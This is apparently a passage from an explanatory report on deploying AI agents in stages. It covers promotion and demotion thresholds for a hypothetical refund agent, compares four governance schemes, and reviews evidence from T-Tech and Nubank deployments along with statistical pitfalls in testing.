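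The shop should fix the thresholds before the runs because it will be tempted to adjust them afterwards. A manager who has spent months on the agent and sees six missed escalations may decide that 6% is acceptable, or that two of the six tasks were unfair. Either could be true, but if the shop considers such arguments only when the agent fails, it will remove bad tasks that count against the agent and keep those that count in its favor. It should review the answer key before it sees the results, and apply any new threshold only to the next round.

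Thresholds also have to account for the size of the test. After 600 cases without a serious violation, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 0.5%. At 50 live requests a week, that would be at most about one serious violation a month on average, and a wrong payment would cost no more than $50. The shop can decide whether to accept that risk.

### Promotion by skill

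An agent may be ready to do one part of its job alone but not another. T-Tech's staff accepted far more of the model's clicks than of its messages, so a single permission level would be too strict for the clicks or too loose for the messages. Similarly, the refund agent could refund damaged goods on its own while staff still approve gift-card refunds.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) bases its scheme on this, giving every skill its own level. But each skill then needs its own evidence. If the shop's 600 clean cases cover six skills equally, it has 100 cases for each, and the upper bound on serious violations rises from 0.5% to about 3% per skill. T-Tech had this problem with rare types of customer request, and left them in the suggestion stage until it had enough examples.

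Meeting the thresholds should allow a promotion but not trigger it. Weber and Taneja also require a person to authorize each promotion, and the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends naming one owner for expanding an agent's authority and one for accepting the risk. A person can take into account things that the thresholds don't cover, such as a sale that starts next week. Zhao and colleagues list six questions for this review:

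- What data supports each of the agent's claims?
- Which tools can it call?
- Which calls change something?
- How does it express uncertainty or decline to act?
- What confirms that an action worked, and what triggers its reversal?
- Which stage of testing supports the authority it would get?

### Automatic demotion and retesting

Weber and Taneja let software demote an agent without waiting for a person. This makes sense for refunds, because a needless demotion wastes some staff time, while a delayed one could lead to many more wrong payments.

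The shop has to set the demotion threshold loosely enough to allow for chance. Suppose it audits 100 random refunds a week and demotes the agent if more than three are wrong. It would demote an agent with a true error rate of 1% about once a year by bad luck. If the agent's error rate rose to 5%, the shop would have a 74% chance of demoting it in the first week.

The audits have to be random. Weber and Taneja's trigger is the share of outputs that people correct, but at their highest level people step in only for exceptions. If fewer people look at the agent's work, they will correct less of it, so an agent that is getting worse may appear to improve.

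T-Tech watches several signals for each type of request, including how often staff reject the final step, how often they fix earlier steps, and how many customers come back. If any signal gets too bad, software turns off automation for that type of request only. The agent goes back to making suggestions, the company retrains it on the new corrections, and staff again check the end of every session before it may work alone.

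A change to the agent or its surroundings can also invalidate old evidence. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customers' data before it replied, because the instructions had never explicitly required it. GPT-4.1 had inferred that it should. Simply switching to the stronger model would therefore have given customers a worse agent. After the team added one instruction, the GPT-5 version did better than the old one on most tests and with live customers.

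Hsu and colleagues recommend listing in advance which changes invalidate the evidence and which require only some new tests. For the refund agent, the list could look like this.

| Event (invented) | What happens to the agent | What it needs to regain its permissions |
|---|---|---|
| One serious violation | Staff approve every refund | A fix, new tasks for that error, and a new count of clean cases |
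| More than 3 errors in 100 audited refunds | Staff approve refunds of the affected kind | All five thresholds for that kind |
| New model | Returns to the sandbox | All sandbox tests, then shadow mode and approval |
| New tool for sending replacements | Can't use the tool on live cases | Sandbox tests of the tool alone and combined with the others, then approval |
| Refund window cut from 30 days to 14 | Staff approve refunds requested after day 14 | Updated answer keys and new tasks around the 14-day limit |

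The shop can keep using the old version while it tests a new model, as long as the provider still offers the old one. The shop may not notice some changes, such as a provider's update to the model, which is another reason to give each permission an end date.

### Four schemes compared

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes another scheme, meant to help companies judge whether an agent is ready for use. It rates the controls around the agent in 12 areas, such as authority, memory and human oversight, each on a scale from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored and recorded well enough to reconstruct).

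| Scheme | Stages | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice (Weber and Taneja) | Observe, draft in a sandbox, act after approval, act alone | Few corrections, fewer than before, and a person's authorization | Too many corrections or too many unfamiliar cases |
| CAGE-1 (Sure) | Experimental, assisted, supervised, controlled, assured | A score of 3 or 4 in every high-risk area before live use | No automatic rule, but monitoring and periodic review |
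| Release gates (Qi and colleagues) | Replay of known failures, stress tests in a sandbox, shadow mode or limited release | Limits on violations, attacks and catastrophic events | Automatic reversal after a violation |
| Service operations (Zhao and colleagues) | Fixed data sets, replay, sandbox, shadow mode, limited release | Evidence from the stage that matches the authority requested | Return to shadow mode if unsupported actions rise or the data changes |

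The schemes all start an agent with little authority, but they measure different things. CAGE-1 assesses whether a company could stop a wrong payment and later show who approved it. It doesn't set a maximum error rate, so an agent with excellent controls could score well and still hand half its cases to staff. The Digital Apprentice measures how often people correct the agent, but covers limits on the agent's tools in much less detail.

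Weber and Taneja's condition for improvement requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three test periods earlier. An agent that has never needed a correction could never move up, because its rate can't fall below zero. An agent that isn't improving has close to an even chance of meeting the condition by luck in any one period. A shop would do better to require a low correction rate and leave out the requirement to improve.

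Qi and colleagues come closest to giving usable numbers, reporting that many teams working on safety-critical systems accept catastrophic failures in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test cases. Showing that an agent meets that threshold takes about 3,000 cases without a catastrophic failure, which is practical in a sandbox but would take the shop more than a year at 50 live requests a week. The most useful principle from Zhao and colleagues is that claims about an agent can't go beyond the highest stage it has been through, so an agent that has passed only sandbox tests can't be said to work in live use.

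A shop could combine the schemes by checking its controls with CAGE-1, setting hard limits as Qi and colleagues recommend, and tracking each skill separately, as the Digital Apprentice does.

### How much evidence supports staging

Most of these schemes are proposals. Sure's cases are illustrative. Weber and Taneja report a pilot in which a language model graded written answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition. The pilot didn't test whether their promotion rule picks agents that go on to work well. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose similar steps for smaller companies, from agents that only read to agents that handle standard cases alone. They state that they have no field study.

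Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems for service operations. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. Neither of those two had results from a controlled comparison in live use.

T-Tech provides the most detailed results by stage. The company first recorded how staff worked and trained a model on the records. The model then made suggestions, and staff accepted or corrected them. Finally, the model acted alone when a second model, trained on the staff's decisions, rated its action as likely correct. At first, staff still had to confirm the end of each session. The company later removed that check and compared the arrangements on different groups of customers.

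| Change tested at T-Tech | Customers per group | Average staff time per customer |
|---|---|---|
| From staff alone to automation | 15,500 | 227 to 139 seconds (−39%) |
| From a scripted chatbot to automation | 77,000 | 125 to 105 seconds (−16%) |
| From automation with a final check to automation without it | 17,000 | 188 to 150 seconds (−20%) |

The last comparison directly tests a move between two stages. The paper gives the saving as 25%, but its averages work out to 20%. Reviewers who didn't know which group a case came from found no significant difference in how correctly the problems were resolved. The comparison is good evidence that removing the check saved time without a large loss of quality, but weaker evidence about rare harm, because an error affecting one customer in 1,000 would affect only about 17 people in the group and hardly change the average. T-Tech also limited automation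 to low-risk steps, and staff still took part in 55% of sessions.

Across 11 versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent, those that failed fewer tests before release also tended to get better customer survey scores in live use. The first version could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff. Later versions could track a card, then read the customer's details, and finally order a replacement. The best version raised the agent's survey score by 37 points and the share of customers who solved their problem without help from staff by 29 percentage points.

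That supports using test results to decide on a release, but only to rank versions of the same agent. Across different jobs, a larger improvement in tests didn't mean a larger rise in survey score. The failure rate of Nubank's debt agent fell by only 3.5 percentage points, yet its survey score rose by 40 points. Its credit-limit agent improved by 15 and 11 percentage points on two checks, but its survey score rose by only 4.5 points. Gupta and colleagues also changed the agents' instructions and tools together, so the results don't show what each new tool contributed.

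Neither company compared a staged release with giving an agent all its powers at once. The two deployments show that staging is practical and compatible with large savings, but they don't show that it prevents harm. The main argument for staging is still that limits cap losses while the failure rate is uncertain. There is even less evidence for particular thresholds. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) finds no widely accepted standard for when a company has tested an agent enough. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the deployed agents they surveyed were evaluated mainly by human judgment.

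### When stages become a formality

A company can go through all six stages without learning anything, for example if it promotes the agent on a planned date regardless of the results. The approval stage is the most vulnerable to this. Hsu and colleagues therefore classify an agent by what reviewers actually do. If the logs show that people approve everything within seconds, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest and has to meet the requirements for that higher level of autonomy.

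The shop can apply the same idea when it plants wrong requests to test its reviewers. If staff catch fewer than, say, nine in ten of them, the cases from that period don't count toward promotion. The shop should also keep a record of refused promotions. If every version has passed every stage, either the agents are very good or the thresholds are too easy to meet. Nubank dropped unpromising versions because of their test scores, and T-Tech held back request types with too little data, so the stages affected decisions at both companies.

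### When early cases are easier

Early cases are often easier by design. The World Economic Forum recommends starting with work where errors have minor consequences and people can reverse them. This limits harm but also makes the agent's early record a poor guide to later work.

Suppose the refund agent gets 99% of simple orders right, but only 85% of orders with several items or payment methods. If 95% of the requests in the limited release are simple, its error rate is 1.7%. If the shop then raises the limit and only 70% are simple, the error rate rises to 5.2%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

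The shop should therefore report results separately for simple and complicated orders, and require enough of each before it raises the limit. It can test more complicated orders without waiting for them to reach the live agent, by writing more of them for the sandbox and keeping shadow mode running on the larger requests that staff still handle. This doesn't help with cases nobody has thought of, which is one reason to raise the limit in small steps.

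### When repeated attempts let a bad agent pass

An agent that isn't good enough will sometimes pass by luck, and the chance that it passes at least once grows with every attempt. Suppose its true rate of missed escalations is 5%, and the threshold is at most two misses in 100 tasks. It then has a 12% chance of passing one test. If the shop makes small changes that have no real effect and tests the agent ten times, each time on new tasks, the chance of at least one pass is 72%.

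Weber and Taneja require test periods that don't overlap, so one good week can't help an agent pass twice. But each new period still gives the agent another chance to pass.

A stricter threshold helps, but more good agents fail. If the shop allowed no misses, the same agent would have only a 6% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. However, a good agent that misses 1% of escalations would pass a single test only 37% of the time, compared with 92% under the original threshold.

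A better solution is to limit the number of attempts and confirm each pass. The shop can use one set of tasks for development, as often as it likes, and keep another for promotion decisions. An agent that passes has to pass again on new tasks before it moves up. The agent with the 5% miss rate would pass both tests only 1.4% of the time, while the good agent would pass both 85% of the time. The shop should also record every failed attempt, so that whoever authorizes the promotion knows how many attempts the agent needed.
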